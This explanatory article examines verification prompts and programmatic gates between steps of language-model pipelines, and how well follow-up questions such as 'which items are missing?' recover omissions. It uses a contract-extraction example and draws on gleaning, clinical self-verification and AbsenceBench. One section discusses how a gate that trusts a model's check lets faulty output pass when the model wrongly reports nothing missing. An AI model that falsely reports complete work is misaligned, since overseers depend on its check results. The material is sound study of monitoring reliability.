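# Verification Prompts Between the Steps of Language-Model Pipelines: How Well They Catch Omissions

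## What is a verification prompt between steps, and what should it catch?

Developers using large language models often split a big job into several calls to the model. For example, one call extracts the facts from a document, and another writes a letter from them. A pipeline is a fixed chain of such calls, each working on the output of an earlier one. A verification prompt is an extra prompt between two steps that has a model check the output so far, usually with some version of "was anything important missed?" Depending on the answer, ordinary code then starts the next step, repeats the last one, repairs the output, stops, or calls a person. This point in the code is called the gate.

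Developers split a job into steps because a model given many tasks at once tends to miss some of them. Anthropic's *Chain prompts*, a 2024 guide to its Claude models, compares this to juggling and says that the more tasks a developer puts in one prompt, the more liable Claude is to "drop something". Course material from Aalto University gives the example of a single prompt that asks a model to analyse a customer review, extract the complaints, sort them, rate their severity and recommend actions, and warns that responses to such a prompt often omit important details. Splitting the work helps, but it also creates a new way to lose information. A later call receives only what the earlier call passed on, so an item omitted at one step stays missing unless something restores it.

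### A contract with twenty obligations

Suppose a company runs a pipeline on a supplier contract that contains 20 obligations, such as paying within 30 days, keeping records for six years, and reporting a data breach within 72 hours. The first call reads the contract and lists the obligations, and the second drafts a compliance memo from the list. The first call finds only 16 obligations, and no later step sees the contract. The memo therefore covers only those 16, but nothing in it looks wrong, because every sentence agrees with the list and every entry on the list agrees with the contract. If the breach-reporting clause is among the missing four, the compliance officer who reads the memo has no cue to look for it.

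Each of the four is an omission, meaning something the source contains and the task requires but the output lacks. Leaving the recitals and the signature block out of a list of obligations is not an omission, because the task doesn't require them. The opposite fault is a commission, something in the output that the model added, altered or got wrong. Examples are a duty to carry insurance that the contract does not impose, or a payment period of 60 days in place of 30.

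Recall and precision measure the two faults on the list. Recall is the share of required items that the first call found, here 16 out of 20, or 80%. Precision is the share of reported items that are right, here 16 out of 16, or 100%. Adding the imaginary insurance duty as a seventeenth entry lowers precision to 16 out of 17, about 94%, and leaves recall unchanged. The altered payment period is harder to score. A strict scorer would count that entry as wrong and the real 30-day obligation as missing, so this one error in a list of 16 would lower recall to 75% and precision to about 94%.

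Evaluating a check takes a different pair of numbers, because a check sorts outputs into faulty and sound. Suppose the company runs the pipeline on 100 contracts and gets 40 lists that lack at least one obligation and 60 that are complete and correct. The check flags 30 of the 40 faulty lists, a detection rate of 75%, and 6 of the 60 sound ones, a false-alarm rate of 10%. Neither rate means much alone, since a check that flags every list has a perfect detection rate but doesn't separate faulty lists from sound ones.

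For omissions, detection and recall can differ widely because detection counts whole lists and recall counts items. If the check notices that the list of 16 lacks the breach clause and flags it, that counts as a full success for detection. If the pipeline then adds only that clause and moves on, recall rises from 80% to 85%, and the memo still lacks three obligations.

### Where the practice comes from

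OpenAI's guide *Prompt Engineering*, online by 27 December 2023, describes a model that lists excerpts from a source relevant to a question. After each excerpt, the model has to determine whether to write another or stop, and with a long document it commonly stops too early. OpenAI recommended sending follow-up queries that ask for any excerpts the model missed on previous passes. It claimed only that better performance "can often be obtained" this way, and gave no figures.

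The other half of the arrangement, the gate, got its familiar description a year later in Anthropic's *Building effective agents* (Schluntz and Zhang, December 2024). It separates workflows, where code fixes the path in advance, from agents, where the model directs its own process. The simplest workflow is prompt chaining, in which each call processes the output of the one before. The developer can add programmatic checks, labeled "gate" in the diagram, on any intermediate step to make sure that the process is "still on track". One example is close to the contract pipeline: write an outline, check that it meets certain criteria, then write the document from it. Prompt chaining is meant to trade speed for accuracy by making each call an easier task.

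Anthropic's essay also described a loop in which one call produces a response and another evaluates it and gives feedback. In a complex search, the evaluator decides whether to search further, which is close to checking whether anything is missing. The essay says the loop suits tasks with clear evaluation criteria, where a person's feedback would demonstrably improve the response and a model can give similar feedback. The essay spread well beyond Anthropic's customers. For example, Cloudflare's *Agentic patterns* reworks its patterns as code samples.

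### Do the model makers still recommend it?

OpenAI's 2026 guidance puts much of the checking inside the task prompt. ice-ice-bear's *GPT-5.4 Prompt Guide Essentials* (2026), a blogger's digest of OpenAI's guide to that model, lists a "completeness contract" and a "verification loop" among four techniques to try before increasing the model's reasoning. Synthflow, a vendor of voice agents, adapted the completeness contract by instructing the model to keep a checklist of the caller's requests and treat the task as incomplete until every item is covered. Synthflow said it did this because the older GPT-5.2 sometimes silently dropped the second part of a two-part request.

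OpenAI's guides give similar advice. The July 2026 version of *Prompt engineering* has a sample prompt that tells the model to break a query into its sub-requests and confirm that each is complete. *Using GPT-5.5* suggests that the model inspect a rendered page for missing content, and that an implementation plan state where it addresses each requirement. *Using GPT-6.2*, the newest of these guides, advises developers to ask the model to verify that it has completed the requested work, and the accompanying prompt asks it to account for every part of the user's request.

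These instructions concern the parts of a request, though, and anyone can count the parts of "check my appointment and update my phone number". A contract is harder because nobody running the contract pipeline knows beforehand that the right number is 20.

In the October 2026 version of *Prompting best practices*, Anthropic says that Claude now handles most multistep reasoning internally, but that explicit chaining is still useful when a developer needs to inspect intermediate outputs or enforce a particular pipeline. The most common chain, according to Anthropic, is self-correction, in which Claude drafts a response, reviews it against criteria, and refines it. Each step is a separate call so that the developer can log the result or branch on it. Anthropic also recommends asking Claude to verify its answer against test criteria before it finishes, and claims that this catches errors reliably,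 especially in coding and mathematics.

Claude Opus 5 is the exception, because Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* tells developers to remove verification instructions. It says the model checks its own work unprompted, so removing them saves tokens "with no loss in quality". The same advice covers older scaffolding that adds separate verification steps. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* also recommends shorter prompts, reporting that leaner system prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15% in a sample of internal coding-agent runs and cut total tokens by 41–66%. But OpenAI recommends cutting repeated instructions, examples and wordy tool descriptions, so the figures are weak evidence about verification prompts in particular.

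The Opus 5 advice is a vendor's statement about one model, without published numbers on that page, and Anthropic itself warns developers to re-test model-specific techniques before applying them to another model. The advice also seems unlikely to help with the second step of the contract pipeline. The model that drafts the memo cannot find the missing breach clause, however carefully it checks its own work, because it has no contract to compare the list with. The first call does have the contract, so the advice may well hold there. But if that call checks its work internally and passes on only a finished list, the gate has no check results to act on. A developer who wants a record of the check, or a chance to stop the run, still needs an explicit step.

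### Three kinds of check

"Check" covers at least three different things in this literature, and they differ in what they hand to the gate.

| Check | Applied to the list of 16 | What the gate reads |
|---|---|---|
| Code that tests a format or a count | Does every entry have a clause number and a quotation that occurs word for word in the contract? | Pass or fail |
| A prompt that asks for a verdict | "Does this list contain every obligation in the contract? Answer 1 or 0." | One digit |
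| A prompt that asks for more items | "Which obligations in the contract does this list lack?" | A list, possibly empty |

Code is the cheapest of the three to run and gives the same answer every time. OpenAI pointed out in its early guide that a program can verify citations by matching strings against the source documents. That test would catch the imaginary insurance duty if the model had to quote a clause for it. It would pass the list of 16, since all 16 quotations are genuine. Code can find an omission only where it has an expected set to compare with. It has no such set when checking the list against the contract, but the list itself supplies one for checking the memo, and a few lines of code can test whether the memo mentions every entry number. This second check is worth making. In *Using GPT-5.6*, OpenAI warns that a program may return the correct records while the model's final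 message omits a required field, and it tells developers to test both.

A verdict prompt can check meaning, which string matching can't. In *How to confirm that you got the correct value from a text*, a contributor to OpenAI's developer forum suggests showing the model the query, the context and the answer, then asking it to confirm with a single digit whether the answer is correct. The application parses the digit and continues if the answer is confirmed. The contributor also suggests reading the log probabilities, which record how likely the model found each possible digit. A program could then treat a 1 with a low probability differently from a 1 with a high probability. (OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models no longer accept requests for log probabilities, so with them the application gets only the digit.) When obligations are missing from a list, a 0 can signal that the list has a fault but can't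 identify which obligations to add.

A verification prompt can ask for more items, which the pipeline can use directly. OpenAI's follow-up query for missed excerpts does this, as does gleaning, which shows a model the items it extracted and asks for the rest. An empty reply counts as a pass. But the model may supply items that aren't missing, or aren't obligations at all, so improving recall can lower precision.

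OpenAI's early guide also includes a prompt that asks the model to count how many of the facts required in a correct answer actually appear in it. This seems well suited to catching omissions, but it was meant for evaluation, where the developer already has a list of the required facts. The company with the supplier contract has no such list, which is why it needs the first call. A pipeline can try to get around this by having a model list the required facts from the source first, but the quality of the check then depends on that list.

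### A program decides, but on whose judgment?

All three checks end in a value that code can act on. In the contract pipeline the gate might be no more than this:

```
missing = ask_model(contract, obligations,
                    "Which obligations does this list lack?")
if missing is empty:
    draft_memo(obligations)
else:
    call_a_person(obligations, missing)
```

This is programmatic oversight in a fairly literal sense, because a program rather than a person decides whether the next step runs. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, a coding agent, says that without a check that returns pass or fail, the only signal available is that the work "looks done", and the user has to do the verifying.

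People write the rule and may be alerted to a problem, but they no longer read each list. Unless the check is done entirely in code, the program doesn't evaluate the contract and only acts on the model's answer. If the model returns an empty list of omissions when four obligations are missing, the program moves on to the next step as it would if the original list were complete.

So the quality of the oversight depends on the quality of the answer, and two separate choices affect that. The first is who checks. The producing model may check its own output, either in the same conversation or in a new call (both are self-checks), or the developer may use a different model, a piece of code or a person. A check is independent to the extent that its mistakes do not depend on the producer's. The second choice is whether to ask the checker for a verdict, for missing items, or for a comparison against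 a list of required facts. The developer can put any of these questions to any checker that can read the contract.

Engineers can easily change the question and the checker at the same time and credit the wrong one. If an engineer stops asking the original model "is this complete?" and instead asks a second model to "list what is missing", better memos show that the combination works but not which change helped. OpenAI's early guide has an example that keeps the checker fixed while a model judges a student's solution to a mathematics problem. The model misses the error when asked outright whether the solution is correct, but notices it when told to work out its own solution first and then compare the two. A further version moves the model's own attempt into a separate query that leaves out the student's work, so that the student's answer cannot bias it. OpenAI offered this as an illustration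 and did not report how often it works, but a different checker can't explain the change because the model is the same throughout.

Even one adjective in a verification prompt can affect what the model reports. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* notes that if a code-review prompt asks for only high-severity issues, the model may follow the instruction literally and report less. It recommends asking for everything and filtering in a separate pass. A verification prompt that asks whether anything "important" was missed carries the same risk. The model may detect that the six-year record-keeping duty is absent from the list, rate it as minor, and leave it out of the reply.

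## What does asking "did you miss anything?" recover?

Gleaning can often recover some of the four obligations missing from the contract pipeline's list of 16. Developers usually run it as a loop, which might look like this:

```
obligations = extract(contract)
for round in 1 to max_rounds:
    reply = ask_model(contract, obligations,
                      "Which obligations does this list lack?")
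    new_items = remove_duplicates(reply, obligations)
    if new_items is empty:
        stop
    obligations = obligations + new_items
```

The model extracts a list of items from the contract, then sees the contract and the list together and names any missing items. Code adds any new items to the list and prompts the model again with the longer list. The loop ends when a reply contains nothing new or the program reaches its maximum number of rounds.

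The second call needs to include the list from the first, because otherwise it just repeats the first extraction and will probably return much the same 16 obligations. Even with the list included, repeats can be common. In *Assessing the quality of information extraction*, Seitl, Kovářík and colleagues (2024) split four long documents into 15 pieces each and ran them through a version of GPT-4, keeping everything extracted so far in the conversation. They then gave the model a piece it had already processed and compared the new entities with the old ones. For the first two pieces, no names overlapped, but for the ninth, about 74% of the entities were repeats. They link this to models' tendency to overlook material in the middle of a long context.

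Code that removes duplicates by plain string matching catches only identical wording. "Report a data breach within 72 hours" and "notify the customer of security incidents within three days" may well be the same obligation. If the code keeps both, the list grows with no gain in recall, and the loop runs another round because the duplicate was counted as new. Looser matching could merge two payment duties with different deadlines, which would create a new omission.

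### GraphRAG and the "MANY entities" prompt

The best-known use of gleaning is in GraphRAG, a Microsoft system for answering questions about large collections of documents, which Edge, Trinh and colleagues (2024), in *From Local to Global*, describe. GraphRAG cuts the documents into chunks, has a model extract the entities in each chunk (such as people, places and organisations) and the relationships between them, and builds a graph from the results. Longer chunks need fewer model calls, but the model finds less in them. In a sample from HotPotQA, a question-answering dataset, GPT-4 extracted almost twice as many entity references from chunks of 600 tokens as from chunks of 2,400. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

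Edge and colleagues used gleaning to make up for this. After the first extraction, the program shows the model its entities and asks whether it extracted every entity. Logit bias, which makes chosen tokens more likely, forces a yes or a no. If the model answers that it missed some, the program sends a message that "MANY entities were missed in the last extraction", and the model extracts again, up to a fixed number of rounds. The program has no count of the missing entities, so it sends the same message whether there are one or thirty.

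Edge and colleagues say that gleaning lets them use larger chunks without losing quality or adding noise. Their evidence is a chart of the number of entity references at each chunk size, with different numbers of gleaning rounds, which can't establish either claim. The count goes up when the model finds a real entity, but also when it lists the same entity twice or makes one up, and there is no answer key to tell these cases apart. The paper's main experiments don't isolate gleaning either, because they compare GraphRAG with other ways of answering questions. Edge and colleagues acknowledge that comparing fabrication rates would strengthen their analysis. They merge entity names by exact string matching and argue that leftover duplicates do little harm, because the system typically groups them before it writes its summaries.

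*Audit, Alignment, and Optimization of LM-Powered Subroutines* (2025) gives some support to the chunk-size result. It scored the quotes that a system called CommentNEPA picked out of public comments against quotes that experts had picked, and recall fell as the documents got longer. One possible reason is that models overlook relevant text in long inputs, but the paper gives at least three others. For example, some experts marked long unbroken passages, which lowers measured recall whatever the model does. Still, a developer whose pipeline misses four obligations in a contract should probably try extracting obligations from a few clauses at a time before adding a verification prompt.

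### When should the loop stop?

A fixed number of rounds is the simplest rule, and it makes the number of model calls predictable. Microsoft lists gleaning as one of the four parts of GraphRAG's default extraction prompt, and the configuration reference on Mintlify gives a default maximum of one round.

GraphRAG can also stop earlier, when the model answers that nothing is missing. Wang, Kong and colleagues (2025) tested how much the timing of that question matters in *ROGRAG*, a similar graph system for specialised fields. In one version, the model extracted entities, judged whether it needed to continue, and stopped if it answered no. In the other, the program told the model that more entities might exist and had it extract again before asking whether it needed to continue.

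| | Entities | Relationships | Accuracy on exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict first | 20,739 | 19,857 | 0.61 |
| Extract again first | 21,838 | 26,847 | 0.69 |

This suggests that the model often marked its list complete too early. But the second version always makes at least one more extraction call, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of question order from that of the extra extraction. It also covers only one small model (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct) and one dataset, on seed science. When Wang and colleagues then improved the extraction prompt, mainly by specifying the entity types and splitting up the examples, accuracy rose again, to 0.74, a gain more than half as large as the one from changing the loop.

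For the contract pipeline, this suggests asking "which obligations are missing?" at least once before trusting an answer to "is the list complete?". A model's claim that something is missing also needs checking. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a second check that required quotes from the clinical note overturned 79 of 299 claims that a fact was absent.

The remaining rule is to continue until a round finds nothing new. A dense contract then gets more rounds than a short one, but the rule still needs a maximum in case the model keeps producing entries. *Wontopos Tablet 2* (2026) describes a memory-search system in which each repeat search excludes earlier results, and the system stops when a search finds nothing further. The paper points out that a loop could mistake a broken search for "nothing new" and stop. A timeout or an unreadable reply could cause the same mistake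 in the contract pipeline, so the code should treat an error differently from an empty list.

An empty list does not prove that the extraction is complete. *Linguistic Blind Spots in Clinical Decision Extraction* (2026) found that a model recovered 58% of the decisions written in a telegraphic style but only 24% of those in narrative prose. Much of this gap came from where the model began and ended each passage, and it shrank from 34 points to 12 when the researchers accepted partial overlaps. If misses follow a pattern like this, the model may overlook the same kind of sentence in every round, such as an obligation buried in a long narrative clause.

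Seitl and colleagues also ran between zero and five repeat extractions on one document of about 12,000 characters to see how the benefit changes with each round. The first repeat helped most, and from the third onward most scores stalled or got worse. A score for avoiding bias fell in every round, from 0.56 to 0.42, which they took as a sign of growing hallucination risk. All these scores evaluate the extracted data as a summary of the document, so they don't measure recall. Seitl and colleagues settled on three repeats for documents of that length, but warned that the right number depends heavily on the text and on what the developer wants extracted.

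### Are the extra items right?

Rajah (2026), in *post-graph-rag*, tested gleaning on 40 chunks of Wikipedia text, with Llama-3.3-70B as the extraction model. One gleaning pass per chunk raised the number of relations from 321 to 450 and the number of entities from 403 to 447. Rajah calls this a gain in recall, but the experiment, like the GraphRAG chart, counts relations without comparing them with an answer key. Fixed rules in the pipeline reject vague or malformed entries, but a well-formed relation can still be false.

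The run with gleaning also used a feature that merges different names for one entity, such as "Babbage" and "Charles Babbage", and it lost one of its 40 chunks when the gleaning pass on that chunk returned nothing usable. Both differences would tend to lower the counts, so gleaning may have added more than the totals show. But each setup was run only once, and the choice of model mattered at least as much as gleaning. With one gleaning pass and otherwise identical settings, Llama-3.3-70B produced 449 relations and MiniMax-M2.7 produced 705.

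In two studies that checked the extra items, far more were wrong than right. In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026), a later run of GPT-5.4 kept 13 research papers that four earlier screening workflows had all rejected. On reassessment, 11 were clearly irrelevant and two deserved a full reading. *More Rounds, More Noise* (2026) tested having a model check a piece of work for errors repeatedly. A second round raised recall but lowered precision from 0.297 to as low as 0.168, adding about four or five false reports for each new true one. Screening and review differ from extraction, so these ratios may not carry over.

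Whether that is worth it can be worked out for the contract. Suppose a second pass adds five entries to the 16 correct ones, of which three are real obligations and two are not. Recall rises from 16 out of 20 (0.80) to 19 out of 20 (0.95). Precision falls from 1.00 to 19 out of 21 (0.905). A common way to combine the two is F1, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

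The F1 score is twice the number of correct entries, divided by the number of reported entries plus the number of required ones. The first list scores 32/36, or 0.889, and the longer one scores 38/41, or 0.927, so the second pass was worth making on this measure.

The formula implies that a second pass raises F1 whenever the share of its additions that are correct exceeds half the old F1. In the example, that threshold is 0.444, and three of the five additions were correct, a share of 0.6, so F1 rose. If the model had added four false obligations along with the three real ones, the share would have been 0.43 and F1 would have fallen to 0.884. The condition for raising precision is stricter, because the additions must be correct more often than the entries already on the list.

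F1 gives recall and precision equal weight, which may not suit the company. The compliance officer can strike out a false obligation in a minute if the memo cites a clause for it, but a missing breach-reporting duty could lead to a fine. A false entry in a graph may matter even less than a false obligation in the memo, which would get its own paragraph. Wang and colleagues argue that wrong entities in a graph end up as isolated points that retrieval rarely reaches.

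### The clinical extraction study

Gero, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Verification Improves Few-Shot Clinical Information Extraction*, measured both sides of this trade-off against answer keys. Their pipeline has four steps, and each one calls the same model with a different prompt:

1. The extraction step produces a list from the clinical text.
2. The omission step looks for elements that the list lacks.
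3. The evidence step finds a passage in the text for each element.
4. The prune step removes elements that the passage doesn't support.

In the paper's example, a patient note contains two diagnoses, hypertension and a right adrenal mass. The extraction step finds only hypertension. The omission step adds the adrenal mass but also wrongly adds liver fibrosis. The evidence step then extracts the passage in which doctors rule out liver fibrosis, and the prune step deletes that diagnosis.

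Gero and colleagues tried this on several tasks, including listing the treatment groups in 100 abstracts of clinical trials and listing medications and their status (active, discontinued or neither) from 105 short snippets. For longer inputs, the task was to assign standard ICD codes for diagnoses and procedures, using 250 hospital reports from one database and 250 discharge summaries from another. These codes don't appear in the text, so the model has to find each diagnosis or procedure and then convert it to a code. For long inputs, the omission step ran five times and then continued until it found nothing new, which combines two of the stopping rules.

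The full pipeline raised F1 on every task in the main comparison with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4. The average gain was 0.056, with a range from under 0.01 to more than 0.11. A single prompt containing the instructions for all the steps did slightly worse than the plain extraction prompt, so the separate calls seem to matter.

The study also tested the steps separately, on medication names with GPT-3.5 and on ICD-10 codes with GPT-4:

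| Steps | Medication names: precision / recall / F1 | ICD-10 codes: precision / recall / F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction only | 0.929 / 0.928 / 0.929 | 0.544 / 0.448 / 0.487 |
| With omission | 0.881 / 0.946 / 0.913 | 0.553 / 0.501 / 0.517 |
| With prune | 0.949 / 0.916 / 0.932 | 0.557 / 0.451 / 0.504 |
| All four steps | 0.942 / 0.928 / 0.935 | 0.558 / 0.498 / 0.533 |

Asking for more lowered F1 on medication names, where recall rose by about two points and precision fell by about five. It raised F1 on ICD-10 codes, where recall rose by about five points and precision did not fall. A rough calculation from the averages explains the difference. About a quarter of the added medications were correct, well below the 46% needed to raise F1 on that task. Nearly two-thirds of the added codes were correct, well above the 24% needed for codes.

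The first extraction found 93% of the names in the medication snippets, which averaged 382 characters, but only 45% of the codes in the discharge summaries, which averaged 1,400 words. The omission step therefore had more left to find in the summaries. Gero and colleagues suggest that on longer inputs this step probably finds evidence that a single extraction missed. That seems plausible, but the two tasks also differ in the model, the type of answer and the number of rounds, so we can't attribute the difference to length alone.

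*Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026), a newer study, found no such benefit when it used a model to find names and other identifying details in clinical notes. A second pass over whole notes had the same recall as a single pass, 0.850, when scored against the study's improved answer key. In three runs on 100 notes, false positives ranged from 532 to 1,524. The paper argues that repeated passes help elsewhere because they return to separate chunks of a long text, and that the second pass here had no new information.

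The lack of new information can't be the whole explanation, since the omission step in Gero and colleagues' pipeline had none either and still raised recall on ICD-10 codes. The starting points were very different, though, at 0.850 and 0.448. The second pass also contributed to the false positives by rewriting the text freely, which caused mismatches when the program lined up the two versions. A developer can avoid these mismatches by having the second pass return only new items, as in the loop for the contract.

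### Why additions need quoted evidence

A prompt that asks what is missing from a list can only add entries. If the model adds a false one, repeating the question will not remove it, and in the next round the model will see it as an established entry. The loop therefore also needs a step that can delete entries.

Asking for a quotation makes that step easier because it gives the checker a specific passage to read. Suppose the two false obligations from the second pass are the invented insurance duty and a duty to provide monthly reports, which the contract says the supplier "may" provide. A string match would catch the insurance duty, because its quotation isn't in the contract, but would pass the reporting duty, because its quotation is. To catch the reporting duty, a checker has to read the sentence and notice that "may" does not mean "must", just as a reader had to understand "ruled out"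 in the patient note's mention of liver fibrosis.

If the prune step removes only the two false entries, all 19 remaining entries are correct and F1 rises to 0.974. If it also deletes one real obligation, recall drops to 0.90 and F1 to 0.947. F1 is still higher than before pruning, but the pipeline has lost one of the three obligations that the follow-up question recovered.

On medications, recall after all four steps was 0.928, the same as at the start, so the whole improvement came from precision. Pruning alone reached an F1 of 0.932, and the omission step added only 0.003. On ICD-10 codes, however, pruning kept nearly all of the recovered items, and recall fell only from 0.501 to 0.498.

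Gero and colleagues didn't test pruning without quotations, so their results can't show how much the quotations contributed. *Reliable End-to-End Material Information Extraction from the Literature* (2025) comes closer to measuring this kind of effect. Extracting materials data from scientific papers in several stages recovered more values than a single pass but also produced more false ones. Requiring the pipeline to track the source of each value raised precision by 8.0% and recall by 4.1% over the same staged pipeline without tracking, to 0.934 and 0.968. The stages divided up the task instead of asking again for missing items, but they created the same problem of additional false values.

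Some pipelines add and remove items in one call. *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models for Schema-Constrained Clinical Information Extraction* (2026) gives the model the transcript and the first extraction in a single audit prompt, with instructions to remove unsupported items and add only clearly supported ones. This takes fewer calls than four steps, but the program has no record of which additions the model considered and rejected unless the prompt requires one.

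Asking for more is the wrong remedy when the first list is already too long. *From Unreliable to Usable* (2026) tested models on cyberattack reports. DeepSeek-V4-Flash listed the software vulnerabilities in them with a precision of only 0.060. Limiting the list to three entries raised precision to 0.381, but macro-F1 (F1 averaged so that each group counts equally) stayed flat, because a shorter list doesn't correct a model's misunderstanding of which vulnerabilities to include. A gleaning prompt would probably have made the original list even longer.

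Recovered items can also disappear at the next step. Chen, Razkenari and colleagues (2026) found in *Is GraphRAG Needed?* that giving a model more of the relevant material didn't improve its answers in proportion. They didn't test gleaning, but a memo-writing call could drop a recovered obligation in the same way, which is another reason to check the memo against the list.

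## Why is a missing item harder to notice than a wrong one?

A checker can test a wrong entry by looking it up, but it has to think of a missing entry before it can look for it. Suppose a reviewer gets the contract pipeline's list of 16 real obligations plus the imaginary insurance duty. The reviewer can search the contract for insurance, find nothing, and delete the entry. Nothing on the list prompts a search for the missing breach-reporting clause, so the reviewer would look for "72 hours" only if they already suspected that the contract set such a deadline.

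Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) give a short proof of this in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*. They imagine a reviewer who can name any item and always gets a correct answer about whether it belongs on the list. With 17 entries, 17 questions expose every false one. But the reviewer learns nothing about items it doesn't name. Two contracts that differ only in such an item would give it identical answers, so it can't be certain that the list is complete. The proof assumes that the reviewer can't ask about every possible item and doesn't know how many there should be. If it knew that the contract had 20 obligations, it would know that four were missing, but not which four.

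The proof applies to people as much as to models, and it only rules out certainty. A reviewer may still think of the right item. A checker that has the contract also has an advantage over the reviewer in the proof, because every missing obligation is somewhere in the text. If the contract has 300 sentences, the checker can go through them and see whether each states an obligation that the list lacks. That takes 300 checks, compared with 17 for the entries on the list, so omissions take more work to find than wrong entries, even with the source at hand.

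### Can a model find a deleted line?

The amount of work involved can't fully explain the difficulty, because models have also missed omissions that a few lines of code would find. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave models an original text and a copy with about a tenth of its lines deleted, and asked for the deleted lines. Its 4,302 examples cover poems, sequences of numbers, and GitHub pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code). For poems, the prompt presents the copy as a student's recitation and asks which lines the student missed. The whole input averages only about 5,000 tokens.

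Fu and colleagues scored F1 because a model could get perfect recall by copying out the entire original. They tested 14 models, and these are some of the scores, in percent:

| Model | Poems | Numbers | Pull requests | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 | 71.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 72.7 | 96.0 | 40.0 | 69.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.3 | 57.5 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
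| Llama 4 Maverick | 32.8 | 58.7 | 29.0 | 40.2 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 4.9 | 21.9 | 17.3 | 14.7 |

The best average was 71.2%, and no model scored above 40% on pull requests. Reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, added 7.6 points to Gemini's average and 2.7 to Claude's. It also added about 8,000 tokens per example, which is more than the input. Fu and colleagues suspect the models were rewriting the original to find the gaps.

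Models tended to do worse when fewer lines were missing, especially on poems and numbers. One possible reason is that a high deletion rate produces runs of adjacent missing lines, and a model that has found the start of a run can keep copying from the original until it reaches a line that wasn't deleted. If the same holds for extraction, a nearly complete list may be the hardest to check. Putting the question after the two texts instead of before them lowered scores on poems by 6 to 13 points for the three models tested, but hardly changed scores on pull requests. A developer could easily try putting the verification question before the contract.

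To see whether omission itself was the problem, Fu and colleagues tested three models on copies with lines added instead of removed. All three scored about 99.5% on poems, while GPT-4.1-mini had found deletions in poems with an F1 of 30.2%. On pull requests, the models scored between 86.2% and 97.1% for additions and between 29.0% and 35.7% for deletions. The difference between additions and deletions averaged 57 points over both domains.

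But the extra lines were about Harry Potter characters, and the model was told this in the prompt. A line about Harry Potter stands out in an old poem even without the original to compare it with. The imaginary insurance duty is much harder to spot because it reads like every other entry on the list. So the comparison probably overstates how much easier it is to find the false entries a pipeline actually produces than missing ones. Inserting ordinary lines from other poems would have been a fairer test.

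### Is attention to blame?

Fu and colleagues propose an explanation based on the architecture behind these models, the transformer. A transformer processes each token by comparing it with other tokens and drawing information from the ones that match best. This process is called attention, and the numbers that represent a token in the comparison are called its key. A deleted line leaves no tokens in the copy, so there is no key for attention to match.

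When a line is missing from a copy, the model can attend to that line in the original but not to the gap in the copy. To find the omission, it has to take the line from the original, search the copy for a counterpart, and determine that there isn't one.

To test this, Fu and colleagues put a marker wherever they had deleted a line, using either the words "missing line" in angle brackets or a row of ten underscores. Average F1 rose for every model:

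| Model | No marker | "Missing line" | Underscores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.9 | 83.3 | 81.3 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 35.5 | 52.1 | 46.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40.2 | 62.1 | 54.5 |

The average gain was 35.7% of the original score, or about 16 points. (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 4 Maverick have identical scores on pull requests with each marker, 46.8 and 36.5. This may be a coincidence or a copying error in the paper.)

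The gains fit the attention explanation, but also several others. A marker gives attention something to match, but it also shows how many lines are missing and where. The model then only needs to find the neighbouring lines in the original and copy what lies between them. People would also do better with markers, and that wouldn't show that they can't attend to gaps. Fu and colleagues didn't measure attention inside the models, and they call their explanation an initial hypothesis. A checker also can't use markers as a remedy because, as *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* points out, placing them requires already knowing where the omissions are.

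Later scores make a hard architectural limit less likely. *Croissant Tasks* (2026) used AI agents to rebuild the benchmark from the paper and tested Claude 4 Sonnet on it. The model scored 98.6% on poems and 100% on numbers. On pull requests it scored 23.4% with one version of the rebuilt code and 44.7% with another, so that result depends heavily on the setup. If a transformer can find almost every line missing from a poem, the lack of a key doesn't prevent it from detecting gaps, and pull requests may be hard for some other reason.

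The numbers in the first table may not hold for current models. Claude 4 Sonnet is now an old model. The top-ranked models on the benchmark's site, AbsenceBench's *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, are from the original study, and neither source gives a score for a model released in 2026.

Even a high score on AbsenceBench wouldn't show that a model can catch omissions in the contract pipeline. AbsenceBench keeps the remaining lines word for word, so any line of the original that isn't in the copy is an omission. A list of obligations paraphrases the contract and rightly leaves most of it out, so the checker has to identify which sentences belong on the list before it can detect that one is missing.

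### Judging an item and producing the whole set

The rest of Chen and colleagues' paper studies that kind of decision by comparing two ways of using the same knowledge. In judging, the model gets one candidate and classifies it as in or out of a set. In enumerating, it produces the whole set, choosing every member and deciding when to stop. They score both with F1 and define the gap as the judging score minus the enumerating score.

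The main experiment uses sets that a program can compute in full, so the answer key is not open to dispute. Each of the 240 items has a list of 15 English words and a simple rule, such as "contains a double letter" or "ends in s". In the enumerating condition, the model lists all the words that fit the rule. In the judging condition, it answers yes or no about each word in a separate call. A second version uses integers and rules such as "is prime" or "is divisible by 3". Both conditions give the model all the candidates, so it never has to recall them from memory.

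| Model, without reasoning | Enumerating words | Judging words | Gap on words | Gap on numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.259 | 0.599 | +0.340 | +0.276 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.483 | 0.769 | +0.286 | +0.213 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.673 | 0.932 | +0.259 | +0.041 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.881 | 0.961 | +0.080 | +0.140 |

An F1 of 0.483 looks surprisingly low for picking words out of a list of 15. Spelling is probably part of the problem, since models read tokens rather than letters, and Qwen2.5-72B didn't judge the words especially well either. Numbers largely avoid this problem, yet the same model, which judged them perfectly, scored only 0.787 when it had to list the matches.

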